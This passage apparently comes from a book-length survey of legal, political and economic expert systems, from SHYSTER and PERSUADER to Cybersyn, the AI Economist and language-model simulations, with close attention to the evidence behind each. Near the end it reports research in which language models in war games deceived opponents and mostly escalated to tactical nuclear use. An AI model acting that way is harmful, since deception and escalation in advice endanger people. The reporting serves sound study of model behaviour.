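SHYSTER's report justifies its prediction by listing similarities and differences between cases, but omits the distances used to calculate it. A lawyer therefore sees an argument for the answer rather than a record of the calculation like Ruth's printout. Popple concluded that the program could give good advice, but he was judging his own system on small sets of cases. It apparently remained a research tool. In 2003 researchers combined it with a rule-based program, using rules to apply the statute and comparison with earlier cases to interpret its open-textured terms. A housing office could use such a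 hybrid to compare Ruth's rent with rents that tribunals had already ruled on.

Popple and Susskind disagreed about how much theory a system like this requires. Susskind held that legal philosophy should supply the model of reasoning. Popple replied that many lawyers reason well without having studied any. He was right that people can build a useful program before philosophers agree, although his choice of attributes and distances was itself a theory of what makes two cases alike.

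### A lawyer's assistant and a forecast for divorcing couples

The Latent Damage System, which Susskind and the lawyer Philip Capper published in 1988, was closer to a commercial product. It helped lawyers work out whether a client could still sue over damage that had stayed hidden for years, such as a crack in a foundation. Capper, who had written the first book on the relevant statute, supplied the rules. The system was meant for competent lawyers who knew the general law of negligence but not the law on latent damage.

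*Deep Models, Normative Reasoning and Legal Expert Systems* (Bench-Capon, 1989) quotes Susskind's estimate that such a lawyer would need five to ten hours to understand the statute, but could solve a problem with the system in five to ten minutes. This is the developer's estimate, and it compares the time needed to understand the whole statute with the time needed to get one answer, which a careful lawyer would still want to check. Bench-Capon also reports that the system's answers sometimes surprised Capper, who agreed with them on reflection. That is better evidence, because it suggests that even a leading expert had not foreseen everything that followed from his own rules. Nobody appears to have run a trial giving the same problems to lawyers with and without the system.

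Split-Up, which Andrew Stranieri, John Zeleznikow and colleagues developed in Australia in the 1990s, predicted how a judge would divide a divorcing couple's property. Australian law requires judges to consider factors such as each spouse's contributions and future needs, but doesn't specify how much weight to give each one. The developers identified 94 relevant factors and arranged them in a tree of 35 smaller questions, whose answers feed into the final percentage split. They wrote rules for some questions and, for the others, trained small neural networks, which are formulas fitted to examples, on 103 past judgments. That would have been far too few judgments to fit one formula with 94 inputs, but each smaller question involves only a handful of inputs.

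The obvious way to test Split-Up is to compare its percentages with those of judges and experienced family lawyers. A close match would help a couple bargain, because both partners would know roughly what a court would do. As with the formula fitted to old housing files, a match would not show that the past decisions were fair. There seems to be no study of whether couples who used Split-Up settled sooner or on better terms.

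### Earlier settlements and more consistent sentences

Berman and Hafner (1989), in *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence to Help Solve the Crisis*, doubted that programs like the one for the Nationality Act would do much for overcrowded American courts. They thought lawyers base their advice on how a judge or jury will probably apply the rules to the facts. Berman and Hafner therefore wanted systems that predict the result.

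Their example is a man who buys a house for $150,000 after the broker tells him that he knows of no water problems. The basement floods, and proper drainage will cost over $20,000. The buyer's lawyer calls the chances uncertain, the broker's lawyer says that the law is in flux, and each side would have to spend about $5,000 on a lawsuit. The proposed system would contain the rules of thumb of experienced litigators, for example that juries sympathise with first-time buyers. Building on a study of product liability claims by Peterson and Waterman, Berman and Hafner estimate the value of a claim by multiplying the loss by several factors:

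```
loss                                            $30,000
chance that the broker is liable                × 0.8
share of the blame that is not the buyer's      × 0.7
adjustment for the people involved              × 1.1
adjustment for timing and tactics               × 0.9
value of the claim                              $16,632
```

If both sides accept this figure, the buyer can expect about $11,600 from a lawsuit after paying his lawyer, and the broker can expect to lose about $21,600. Any settlement between those amounts is better for both. The figure is less precise than it looks, since it falls by more than $2,000 if the chance of liability is 0.7 instead of 0.8. Berman and Hafner made up the numbers as an illustration, and the article doesn't test the method on real claims.

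Berman and Hafner recognized that lawyers who bill by the hour have little reason to buy a program that saves hours. They noted that the insurance industry had paid for Peterson and Waterman's research, and thought the people who sue insurers were unlikely to get similar tools soon. They also saw that if everybody accepted the predicted settlement, courts would produce no new judgments and the law would stop developing, but they expected enough people to reject the predictions to prevent this.

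One proposal for sentencing followed the model of MYCIN, an early expert system for infectious diseases that went from symptoms to a diagnosis and then to a treatment. The crime and its circumstances would take the place of the symptoms, and the sentence would take the place of the treatment. Rules would carry weights, so that illegal use of a firearm might count 0.5 toward "dangerous to society" and possessing drugs another 0.5. MYCIN combined two weights, *a* and *b*, as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), which here gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Another sample rule recommends prison if the total reaches 0.7, so a defendant who had done both would go to prison unless something counted in his favour, such as a regular job.

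The formula treats each weight as independent evidence. Berman and Hafner point out that medical symptoms tend to occur together, so their weights are less independent than the formula assumes. The same is probably true of crime. If many drug dealers carry guns, the two rules partly count the same danger twice, which is enough to put this defendant over the threshold.

Judges in British Columbia already had a simpler tool, a database of more than 40,000 criminal sentences that they could consult from late 1987. A judge entered the crime, the defendant's age group, sex and marital status, and whether there was an earlier serious conviction, and saw a chart of the sentences in matching cases. Berman and Hafner report that many judges found this useful, but give no figures on whether sentences became more consistent. A judge also can't tell from a chart of inconsistent sentences which of them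 were right. Berman and Hafner hoped that building an expert system would push judges to agree on standards. Schmidt and van Besouw, in *AI-Tools, Politics and Legal Theory*, saw a risk that developers who start before the judges agree will end up with a model of one judge's views that the others reject.

### Shallow rules and deep models

By 1989, leading researchers insisted that a legal expert system needed a deep model, but the systems people were using had only shallow ones. A shallow model consists of rules of thumb. For example, a mechanic might tell a beginner that if a car won't start and its headlights don't work, the battery is probably flat. The rule works, although it leaves out the reason. A deep model of the car would represent how its parts affect each other, and one could derive the mechanic's rule from it.

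Bench-Capon accepts that a legal system can't rely on rules of thumb alone, because it has to reach the right answer for legally valid reasons. An experienced immigration officer might guess people's nationality quite accurately from their accent and clothes, but no court could accept these as reasons, because citizenship depends on birth and parentage. However, rules that follow the text of a statute already meet this requirement, and they have several of the advantages people wanted from deep models, such as explanations that refer to the law.

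They stop being enough when the statute uses a term it doesn't define. At the time, a person who claimed a British benefit too late needed "good cause" for the delay. Illness at home could count, unless the claimant lived with someone who could reasonably have been expected to send in the claim. In Bench-Capon's example, earlier decisions might show that a twelve-year-old could be expected to post it and a three-year-old could not, but leave the case of a six-year-old open. A deep model that could settle that case would have to cover child development and perhaps the distance to the post box. He thought that building such a model of the world might prove impossibly difficult.

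Bench-Capon's solution depends on who the system is for. Higher courts get the cases that the rules don't settle, so a system for their judges would need a deep model. But officials make most legal decisions, applying settled rules to ordinary facts, and shallow systems can help them. The British social security department had one that forecast people's retirement pensions. It handled more than 300,000 cases a year and paid back its development cost in less than a year. The rules were complicated, and clerks had tended to overlook the rare ones, but applying them took no judgement. The exceptions were applications from people who had worked abroad, which staff handled by hand.

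A Dutch system called JES, which prepared licences for discharging waste water, worked in a similar way. According to Schmidt and van Besouw, lawyers first picked out the simple applications. JES then asked the questions on the application form and produced a draft licence. Its developers deliberately left out exceptions that hardly ever occurred. Both systems were in full operation, so shallow rules can be good enough if someone can reliably pick out the routine cases. In the Dutch system, this was still a lawyer's job.

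### What happens when the law changes

Bibel's remedy for executive sclerosis was to store norms explicitly, so that one could replace a norm without changing anything else. The Nationality Act project was an early test of this idea, because each newly translated section worked like an amendment to the existing rules. Changes were simple at first, but once there were hundreds of rules, Sergot and colleagues found that even a minor change "was not always easy". The difficulty depended largely on luck, and usually on whether they had happened to choose convenient concepts at the start. For example, they had represented parenthood without a date, which proved inconvenient.

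In *Isomorphism and Legal Knowledge Based Systems*, Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992) set out a principle of isomorphism. Every rule must come from one identifiable passage of the source, though a passage may produce several rules. When parliament amends a section, a maintainer can follow a link from that section to its rules and rewrite them.

Their own project shows how much maintenance there can be. They were building a system for compensation claims against British Coal, the state mining company. In a typical year, its claims staff had to take in:

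| Source of change | Changes per year |
|---|---|
| Judgments in British Coal cases | 10–20 |
| Relevant judgments against other employers | 5 |
| New statutory instruments | up to 20 |
| Technical instructions | 10 |
| Company policy decisions | 10–15 |
| Medical opinion, solicitors' tactics and similar matters | 30 |

This could come to 100 changes a year, or about two a week. Most were small, but they came unpredictably, so an annual update would not have been enough. Isomorphism also helps least with the last row of the table, because when doctors come to accept that a substance causes dermatitis, there may be no amended section to follow a link from.

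Sergot objected that isomorphism works for well-organised statutes, but that many statutes are disorganised after years of amendment, and a faithful copy would be too. Bench-Capon and Coenen answered that parliament would keep amending the original text, so a maintainer who had reorganised it would have to redo that work after each amendment. Their answer seems right for a system that must last for years, while Sergot's approach may suit one that has to explain the law as it stands today. Bench-Capon and Coenen admit that their evidence comes from a single project and that only extensive trials could settle whether the benefits of isomorphism are real.

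Later changes in British law suggest what maintaining the prototypes would have involved. For children born since July 2006, a father doesn't have to be married to the mother to pass on his citizenship. This would affect one definition in the Nationality Act program, but a maintainer would have to keep both the old and new versions, with dates, for decades. The old version still applies to people born earlier, and whether a baby is a citizen today may depend on the status of a father born in 1990.

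The law covered by the Latent Damage System changed in a different way, through a court decision. In 1990, two years after the system was published, the House of Lords held in *Murphy v Brentwood* that owners generally can't sue in negligence for the cost of repairing a defect that has damaged only the building itself. The time limits in the statute stayed the same, so rules about them would still have been correct, but many owners with cracked foundations no longer had a claim to which the limits could apply. A link from each section of the statute to its rules would not have alerted anyone to this, because no section had changed.

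Current efforts to write law as code apply some of these lessons. OpenFisca, a free rules engine that began in the French administration in 2011, stores every rate and threshold with the date from which it applies, and allows several dated versions of a formula. Programmers who use Catala write the code for each article directly beneath its text and can add exceptions without rewriting the general rule, which comes close to isomorphism. Governments have also experimented with law as code, as when New South Wales published its Community Gaming Regulation 2020 as both code and text.

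Evidence on errors and upkeep is scarcer than one would expect after forty years. The discrepancy that Catala's designers found in an existing program for French family benefits shows that a second, independent translation can expose mistakes, but not how common such mistakes are or whether Catala programs have fewer. Advocates of rules as code often say it makes maintenance cheaper, but yearly figures as specific as British Coal's are hard to find.

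The commercial record has the same weakness. Gordon, in *Die Bedeutung von eGovernance für die Öffentliche Verwaltung*, describes a rule-based system that the Australian company SoftLaw supplied to the department responsible for veterans' pensions. An independent review had found that the department's decisions were often inconsistent, poorly justified or wrongly calculated. SoftLaw claimed that its system solved these problems and also raised productivity by 80 percent. Gordon, who favours such systems, advises caution about such claims until independent research confirms them.

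Upkeep also depends on continued funding. In 2025 the US tax agency published the source code of Direct File, its free tax-filing program, which kept the tax rules separate from the screens that taxpayers saw. The agency then withdrew the service before the 2026 filing season. Anyone can still read the rules, but the agency no longer runs a filing service that relies on them being up to date.

### From one statute to many

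The Nationality Act program showed that a student could translate most of a modern statute in two months and that the result would run. It is weaker evidence about larger systems, partly because it left some legal questions to the user. Peter's citizenship, for example, depended on whether his father had had the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971, and the user had to supply the answer. A system for the whole of British immigration law would have to work this out from the 1971 Act as it stood on the relevant day.

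The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of rules. With 150 rules there are 11,175 pairs, and with 500 there are 124,750. Most pairs don't interact, but a maintainer has to know which ones do. Ruth's unintended heating allowance came from a single shared definition. A country with dozens of benefits and taxes has many such connections, and tests on a single statute can't reveal them.

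The systems that reached daily use also handled easier cases than the law as a whole contains. The pension program left out people who had worked abroad, and JES received only applications that a lawyer had already judged simple. Limiting the cases in this way was good design, and there is probably room for many more such systems. But we can't judge from their results how well rules would work on the cases the developers excluded, which a system meant to cover all of the law would have to handle.

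Another limit of JES, unrelated to its size, was that the rules for a single licence don't determine how companies should share a river's capacity to take waste. Dutch law requires the authorities to consider the quality of the water that receives the waste. Schmidt and van Besouw imagine ten companies that each get a licence because the water is still clean enough, and an eleventh that is refused because it no longer is. All eleven decisions may be legally correct, but whether the river's remaining capacity should go to whoever applies first or to the firms that would make the best use of it is an economic and political question.

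## What small political and economic systems showed

A program that drafts licences has a statute to follow, but no statute sets out how to divide a river's capacity among eleven companies or whether to intervene in a neighbouring country's civil war. Political and economic systems therefore had to rely on other sources of knowledge, such as a politician's known views, old wage contracts, records of past wars or a simulated economy.

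These systems are also harder to test. A developer can count how often the output matches people's past decisions, or measure how well a policy scores in a simulation. Finding out whether a system left anybody better off is much harder, and few developers have tried.

### Programs that reasoned from an ideology

In the late 1950s Robert Abelson, a psychologist at Yale, and his students began work on a program that would defend a political outlook the way a person does. It became known as the Goldwater machine because they based its beliefs on those of Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964. In *EP 4.3*, Wardrip-Fruin (2008) reconstructs how it worked from a 1965 paper by Abelson and J. Douglas Carroll.

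The machine stored each belief as a pair, such as "Cuba" and "subverts Latin America", and gave every actor and action a number for how good or bad it was. It also arranged them in a hierarchy, where Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic presidential candidate in 1952 and 1956, was an instance of "liberals", itself an instance of "left-wingers". A user entered a claim and its source, for example that Stevenson says Cuba threatens Latin America.

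To test a claim, the machine first looked for it, or its opposite, among the stored beliefs. If it found neither, it looked at particular cases. It would accept that liberals support anti-colonial policies only if at least half the liberals in its memory had supported one. Stevenson's opposition to Portugal over Angola counted as one example, but if the memory held three liberals, the claim also required an example from another liberal.

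The reply depended on who was speaking and who had done what. If a trusted source reported that a good actor had done a good thing, the machine expressed joy and stored the news. It tried to explain away reports of good deeds by bad actors and bad deeds by good ones, either by searching for evidence of the opposite or by rationalising the deed in one of three ways:

- somebody else was really responsible, as when Red China controls Cambodia;
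- the deed was an accidental by-product of something the actor did intend;
- the deed would lead to a more fitting outcome in the end.

Abelson and Carroll's example of the last of these was the claim that their simulation had produced silly results. The machine could respond that silly results enrich understanding.

They also reported that the program generalised more readily from one action to similar actions than from one person to similar people, and that experimental subjects did the same, though the difference was small. This supports one rule in the program, but it is hardly evidence that the program as a whole reasoned like Goldwater.

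The machine was supposed to be a general model of ideology that could be loaded with any set of beliefs. Wardrip-Fruin, in *EP 4.4* (2008), argues that it failed at this because its procedures were as partisan as its data. They divided the world into good and bad actors and were designed to dismiss anything a disliked source said, even when it matched the machine's own data. Replacing the beliefs would not have produced a "Stevenson machine", since Stevenson's outlook didn't work that way. By 1973 Abelson was describing the program as a model of the "true believer". This matters for Bibel's hope that a machine would be more credible than people with interests of their own, because a reader who checked only the stored beliefs would have missed the bias in the procedures.

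Jaime Carbonell's POLITICS, written at Yale in the late 1970s, represented ideology only in goal trees, which rank what a person cares about. *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (Mallery, 1988), a review of AI models of international relations, explains that the program simulated a debate between a conservative, again based on Goldwater, and a liberal. Both used the same facts and inference methods, and differed only in their goal trees. Suppose the program is given the news that Congress has voted money for a new submarine. If containing communism is at the top of the tree, the program first evaluates how the submarine affects Soviet power, and its output favors the decision. If avoiding war is at the top, it first evaluates what the Soviet Union will build in reply, and its output may well oppose the decision.

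This is close to what Bibel later wanted from a system that shows two politicians where their preferences differ. But POLITICS worked only on stories for which its author had already supplied the background knowledge. Programs of this kind understood a text by fitting it into a "script", such as the usual sequence of events in a restaurant. When they read real newspapers, a filter first removed every article outside their field. Mallery wrote in 1988 that none of the Yale programs had grown beyond small worlds made by hand. Bibel predicted the same year that such worlds could be enlarged.

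Other programs predicted what governments would do. CHINA WATCHER, by the political scientist Akihiko Tanaka, classed countries as friends, enemies, ambivalent or indifferent, looked for the most similar earlier conflict, and predicted that China would respond as it had then. Each year the program reduced the weight of precedents that had ended badly, and it gave more weight to successful ones. On 383 past conflicts, it was right 60 percent of the time about whether China became physically involved and 82 percent of the time about China's verbal statements. These figures measure how often the program matched past decisions, and their significance depends on how varied those decisions were. If China stayed out of 60 percent of the conflicts, a program that always predicted "stays out" would have done as well on involvement.

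Dwain Mefford's program searched for the best Soviet response to the Prague Spring of 1968, when Czechoslovakia's communist government was introducing reforms that Moscow opposed. It found a plan that would have achieved the same political objectives as the actual invasion with half as many troops. Nobody can check this result, because the plan was tested only in the program. Even if the plan would have worked, it would have been a more efficient way to achieve objectives that most Czechoslovaks rejected.

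Mallery concluded that no published system was ready to help with practical foreign policy decisions, and advised against using AI in critical areas of defence. He expected more immediate benefit from email and better indexing, which would give officials more time to think.

### A wage offer for Thompson Inc.

PERSUADER, which Katia Sycara wrote for her doctorate in the 1980s, had a narrower political task: mediating between a company and its union. Like HYPO, it drew on past cases, and it also estimated numerically how satisfied each side would be. *Patching up Old Plans* (Sycara, 1988) follows the program through a dispute at Thompson Inc., a maker of airplane frames.

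| Issue | The union wants | The company wants | PERSUADER's first proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 15% increase | no increase | 10.5% increase |
| Pensions | 7% increase | no increase | 3.5% increase |
| Subcontracting | none | unlimited | for limited periods, and only if union members lose no work |
| Layoffs and promotions | strict seniority | criteria chosen by the company | seniority together with ability |

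The program arrived at this proposal as follows:

1. It looked for recent contracts at Thompson's competitors and found none. The closest match was Baker Inc., which made car chassis in Oregon and had agreed to 10 percent on wages, 4 percent on pensions and subcontracting for limited periods. Baker's contract didn't cover layoffs, so the program took that clause from a firm that made steel cases.
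2. It adjusted the figures for differences between the industries and between Oregon and northern California, which gave 12 percent and 5 percent.
3. It checked whether Thompson could afford this, and found that it couldn't. A maker of truck frames in the same position had passed the extra cost on to its customers. That works only where customers will accept higher prices, which was true of airplane frames, so the program left the offer unchanged.
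4. Thompson had recently made losses of 3 percent. The program found no similar case and fell back on a rule of thumb, which takes half the percentage loss off each increase. That removed 1.5 points from both figures.
5. Finally, it searched for past failures of the same terms. In one case a company had brought in subcontractors instead of recalling workers it had laid off. The arbitrator had suggested wording to prevent this, and the program added it.

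The company then objected to the seniority clause because many of its key employees had little seniority and would be laid off first. When a party objects, PERSUADER first tries to persuade it. Sycara's *Resolving Goal Conflicts via Negotiation* (1988) describes how the program generates arguments meant to change the value a party places on the terms. If it runs out of arguments, it changes the terms. For Thompson, it found an earlier deadlock over the same complaint and copied the solution, which exempts key employees from the seniority rule and lets the company decide who they are.

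Before proposing a change like this, the program checks that the objector gains more satisfaction than the other side loses. It calculates satisfaction with multi-attribute utility theory, which in its simplest form scores each term of the contract between 0 and 1, multiplies the score by a weight for how much the party cares about that term, and adds the results. Suppose the layoff clause has a weight of 0.3 for the company, and the change raises its score from 0.2 to 0.8. The company gains 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. If the clause has a weight of 0.2 for the union and its score falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the union loses 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the program can propose the change.

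The comparison assumes that a point of satisfaction means the same to both sides. If the union's points counted for four times as much, its loss would be 0.24 and the same change would fail. A mediator also has to make this kind of judgement, but in PERSUADER the developer makes it in advance. The developer also made the choice in step 4, where a rule of thumb cost Thompson's workers 1.5 percent of their wages. Since the program starts from old contracts, a union that bargained badly ten years ago lowers the offer another union gets today.

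*Sycara (1991) Problem Restructuring in Negotiation* (2009), a blogger's review of a later paper on PERSUADER, reports that filling the program's store of cases took nine months. The cases came from the literature on labour relations, published arbitration awards, two human experts and the program's own results. The reviewer looked for an evaluation in real disputes and found none. Sycara (1990), in *Dispute Mediation*, describes the negotiations that the program mediated as hypothetical. PERSUADER therefore demonstrated that a program can construct and repair a plausible offer, but it is unknown whether it would have shortened a strike or whether a union would have trusted it.

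### Five thousand attempts to make peace

Robert Trappl, of the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence (OFAI), thought if AI could make war more efficient, it should also be able to help prevent war. In 1986 he proposed that American and Soviet scientists jointly build an expert system for handling crises. From 1992 his group worked instead with records of past conflicts. In *Programming for Peace*, Trappl (2006) presents the results alongside those of other researchers and points out that software for estimating an aggressor's probable losses already existed.

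The main source was Confman, a database developed under the political scientist Jacob Bercovitch in New Zealand. The Austrian group helped extend it from 1995 to 2000. OFAI's *Artificial Intelligence for the Avoidance of Crises and Wars* gives its size as 333 conflicts and 5,066 attempts to manage them, such as negotiations and mediations, with 218 variables for each attempt. The group used it in several ways:

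- Neural networks learned to predict whether an attempt would succeed.
- Self-organising maps, which place similar cases near each other on a chart, revealed clusters.
- Decision trees split the attempts by one question after another. A tree might ask how long a conflict has lasted, and then, for the long ones, whether the two sides are equally strong.
- A search program found the five past cases most similar to a new crisis, so that a mediator could read what had worked in them.

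The networks predicted outcomes significantly better than chance, but their results differed only slightly from those of linear classifiers, which add up weighted variables and compare the total with a threshold. A much simpler method could therefore find most of the information about success that the database could provide. Outcomes were easier to predict after 1989 than before, and decision trees for some regions predicted better than the tree for all regions combined.

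"Significantly better than chance" is easy to achieve with so many records. If half of 5,066 independent attempts had succeeded, a rule that was right only 52 percent of the time would pass the usual statistical test but be of little use to a mediator. The attempts are also not independent. There are about 15 per conflict, often between the same enemies, so a program trained on fourteen of them can more easily predict the fifteenth.

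OFAI suggests that the trees can guide decision-makers toward more successful actions because they show how much each variable influences success, but the data don't support that conclusion. Suppose the United Nations usually sends mediators to conflicts that others have given up on. Its attempts would then fail more often than other mediators' attempts, and a tree would associate UN mediation with failure even if it helped in every case. Finding out what helps would require comparing conflicts that were equally difficult to begin with, which is hard because databases seldom record why a mediator got involved.

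The search for similar cases is more modest and probably more useful, because it leaves the mediator to judge which similarities matter. OFAI reports that political scientists seemed to like the interface, but experts still had to test it before a wider release. The project measured agreement with past outcomes, and there seems to be no record of anyone using the system to mediate a live conflict.

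### Chile's telex machines

Project Cybersyn was a rare attempt by a government to run part of an economy with such methods. After Salvador Allende became president of Chile in 1970, the state took over many of the country's largest firms. In 1971 Fernando Flores, a young engineer at the state development corporation, asked the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help run them. The standard history is Eden Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

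Engineers drew a flow chart of each factory and chose a few figures to watch, such as raw materials, output, energy use and absenteeism, which Beer took as a sign of morale. The factories sent these figures by telex to Santiago, where one of the government's few large computers processed them. Beer turned them into ratios so that people could compare a cement works with a cotton mill. For example, a mill might make 600 rolls of cloth a day when it could make 800 with its present machines and supplies, and 1,000 if the state removed the bottlenecks and invested in it.

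```
productivity  =  actual output / present capacity      =  600 / 800    =  0.75
latency       =  present capacity / possible capacity  =  800 / 1,000  =  0.80
performance   =  productivity × latency                =  0.60
```

Low productivity is mainly the manager's problem, while low latency means that somebody higher up should consider investing.

Daily figures fluctuate, so managers would soon have learned to ignore alerts if they had received one for every bad day. Cybersyn's software used a statistical filter that the British researchers Jeff Harrison and Colin Stevens had just developed. As each new figure arrived, the filter recalculated the probabilities of four explanations: ordinary variation, a one-off event, a lasting change of level, and the start of a trend.

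Suppose the mill's productivity drops from about 0.75 to 0.60 on Tuesday, and experience shows that such a drop is four times as likely to come from a one-off event, such as a power cut, as from a lasting problem, such as a broken loom. On Wednesday the figure is 0.61. If that figure is twenty times as likely with a lasting problem as after a one-off event, the odds become 20 to 4, or five to one, in favour of a lasting problem, and the filter raises an alert. In Beer's design the alert went first to the mill's own manager. It would go to the next level up only if the problem lasted beyond an agreed time, so the ministry would hear only about problems the mill could not solve. For any such plan, Friedrich Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge raises the question of whether a few ratios can capture what workers know.

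In October 1972, truck owners opposed to Allende went on strike and blocked roads into Santiago. The government used the telex network to find out which roads were open, where supplies were running short and which trucks were still available. At the height of the strike, the network carried about 2,000 messages a day. One official later recalled that the network had helped supply Santiago with food using about 200 trucks while some 40,000 drivers were on strike.

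This is the best evidence that any part of Cybersyn made a difference, and it concerns the telex machines. The strike didn't test the filter, because the messages that mattered were those people wrote to each other and acted on. The network's contribution is also hard to judge, because the strike ended in early November after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet, and the estimate of the network's usefulness comes from people who worked for the government.

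There is even less evidence about the rest of the system. By May 1973 the system covered about a quarter of the nationalised firms to some degree. The operations room was a prototype that never entered regular use. Nobody compared factories that received alerts with factories that didn't, and shortages and very high inflation would have hidden most effects in the national figures. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could evaluate it more thoroughly.

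### A tax schedule for four simulated workers

The AI Economist was based on the idea that a program can try out millions of tax systems on a simulated country, far more than an economist could try on a real one. Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and colleagues at the software company Salesforce first described it in 2020 and published it in the journal *Science Advances* in 2022.

In its best-known version, four simulated workers move about a small map, gathering wood and stone, trading them, and building houses for money. Some earn more per house because they are more skilled. Every worker learns by trial and error to earn as much as possible for as little effort as possible. At the start of each tax year, a simulated planner sets the tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and it then shares out the revenue equally. The planner also learns by trial and error, adjusting the rates as the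 workers adapt to them. The method depends on the workers' reactions, whereas Dubarle had complained that the players of the game of government react to what they see.

The planner tried to maximise productivity (total income) multiplied by equality, which is 1 when everybody has the same income and 0 when one worker has everything. If the four workers have incomes of 100, 100, 200 and 400, equality is 0.58 and the score is 0.58 × 800, or about 467. If a tax reduces total income to 720 but leaves them with 150, 150, 180 and 240, equality rises to 0.86 and the score to 620. Someone who cared mainly about growth would reject that result, and the simulation cannot be used to prove them wrong.

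The researchers compared the planner with a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. For the highest incomes it reads

```
top tax rate  =  (1 − g) / (1 − g + a × e)
```

where *g* is the value society places on an extra euro for the rich compared with an extra euro for the average person, *a* describes how thinly spread the highest incomes are, and *e* measures how much reported income falls when tax rises. With *g* = 0, *a* = 1.5 and *e* = 0.25, the best rate is 73 percent. If *e* is 0.5, it is 57 percent. So the answer depends heavily on a figure that economists have argued about for decades.

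In the 2020 version, the planner's taxes scored 16 percent higher than those from the Saez formula, even though some workers had learned to avoid tax by earning a lot in one year and little in the next. The formula was at a disadvantage because it does not account for much of what happened on the map, such as workers trading with each other.

The same team then had people recruited online play a simplified version of the game for money. With human players, a tax schedule based on the planner's did about as well as the Saez formula on equality and productivity, so most of the 16 percent gain appeared only in the simulation. The human result is still respectable for a program that started without any economic theory. But a game with four workers who build houses leaves out most of what a finance ministry worries about. The workers cannot emigrate, hide income, start a company, go back to school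 or vote to replace the planner.

### Language models as citizens and advisers

Since then, researchers have replaced the simple workers with language models that play people. *LLM Economist* (2025), by Seth Karten and colleagues, gives up to 100 simulated workers an income, a job and a personality based on American census data. Each one decides how much to work under the current taxes. Another language model, the planner, proposes rates for the American tax brackets and revises them based on the results. Its taxes produced more total welfare than those from the Saez formula, and the gain grew when the simulated workers could vote for the planner.

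As with the AI Economist, this gain occurred in a simulation. The workers are more varied and can give reasons for what they do, but the language model behind them was trained on a great deal of economics writing. A simulated plumber who works less when taxes rise may therefore be repeating what textbooks say about plumbers. If the textbooks are wrong about *e*, the simulation will probably be wrong as well.

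Researchers have tested simulated citizens against real ones. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered a long social survey as that person. The model matched people's answers 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This suggested that simulations might be a cheap way to consult the public. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran a harder test, with 19 new studies and 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answers and those of their simulated twin averaged only about 0.2, so the twin accounted for roughly 4 percent of the differences between people. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's. Adding detailed information about each person did little to improve predictions of the average answer, which is what a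 ministry planning a tax reform would mostly want to know.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the 2024 survey covered settled attitudes, many of which an interviewer would learn in two hours, while the later studies often put people in situations that nobody had asked them about. A new policy usually does the same. Newer models may do better, but a ministry would need to see them predict responses to reforms introduced after the models were trained.

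Benjamin Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested the foreign policy advice of seven language models with 400 expert-written scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Some models recommended escalation significantly more often than others, and all of them treated countries differently, often recommending less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. The study measured tendencies and did not score the advice as right or wrong. The Goldwater machine was also biased, but Wardrip-Fruin could find its bias by reading how the program worked, while Jensen's team had to infer the language models' biases from thousands of answers.

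Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) had three more recent models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against each other. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the 21 games, and no model chose to surrender. The models reasoned at length about their opponents' intentions and sometimes deceived them. The results would be more informative if they could be compared with those of experienced officials playing the same games, because people also take risks in a war game that they would not take in a war.

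## Whether expert knowledge can be written down

The rule programs of the 1980s and 1990s held only what people had typed into them, and critics concluded that such programs would always lack expertise. They made four arguments: experts can't state everything they know, legal terms don't settle every case, knowledge about an economy is spread among millions of people, and people change their behaviour in response to policies and forecasts. These arguments rest on different premises, and language models have weakened some of the arguments much more than others.

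### Skill that experts can't explain

In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a friend's face in a crowd but can't say how. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. Critics of expert systems argue that a system has only the rules its builders write down, and that the builders depend on experts to tell them those rules. If the best part of an expert's knowledge is tacit, it never reaches the knowledge base, and the system will do worse than the expert.

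Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, and his brother Stuart developed this argument in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They described five stages of learning: novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise. A novice driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named, while an expert no longer applies a rule and changes gear when the engine sounds right. If an interviewer presses the expert for a rule, the expert will probably fall back on the one from driving school, and a program built on that rule will perform like a learner. Builders of expert systems did find the interviews slow, and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the field, called knowledge acquisition its bottleneck.

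One reply is that a program has to reach the right answers, but needn't reach them the way an expert does. The British pension program was useful because clerks overlooked rare rules that were all in print. The argument that expert knowledge can't be written down is stronger where experts rely on perception. A housing inspector may sense that a tenant doesn't really live in a flat because the air is stale and the landlord answers too quickly. She could list these signs afterwards, but the next flat would have different ones.

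### Forty years of common sense

The largest attempt to get past the bottleneck by sheer effort was Cyc, which the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. He thought expert systems failed outside their narrow fields because they lacked common sense, and he set out to have people write it down. Lenat (1995) gives as examples that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter but half a table isn't a table. Books leave such things out because their authors assume every reader knows them.

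Lenat predicted that Cyc would begin to learn by reading ordinary texts once enough knowledge had been entered by hand, according to Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc*, quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025). In 1986 Lenat estimated that reaching that point would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice that. The essay's abstract puts the totals after forty years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars.

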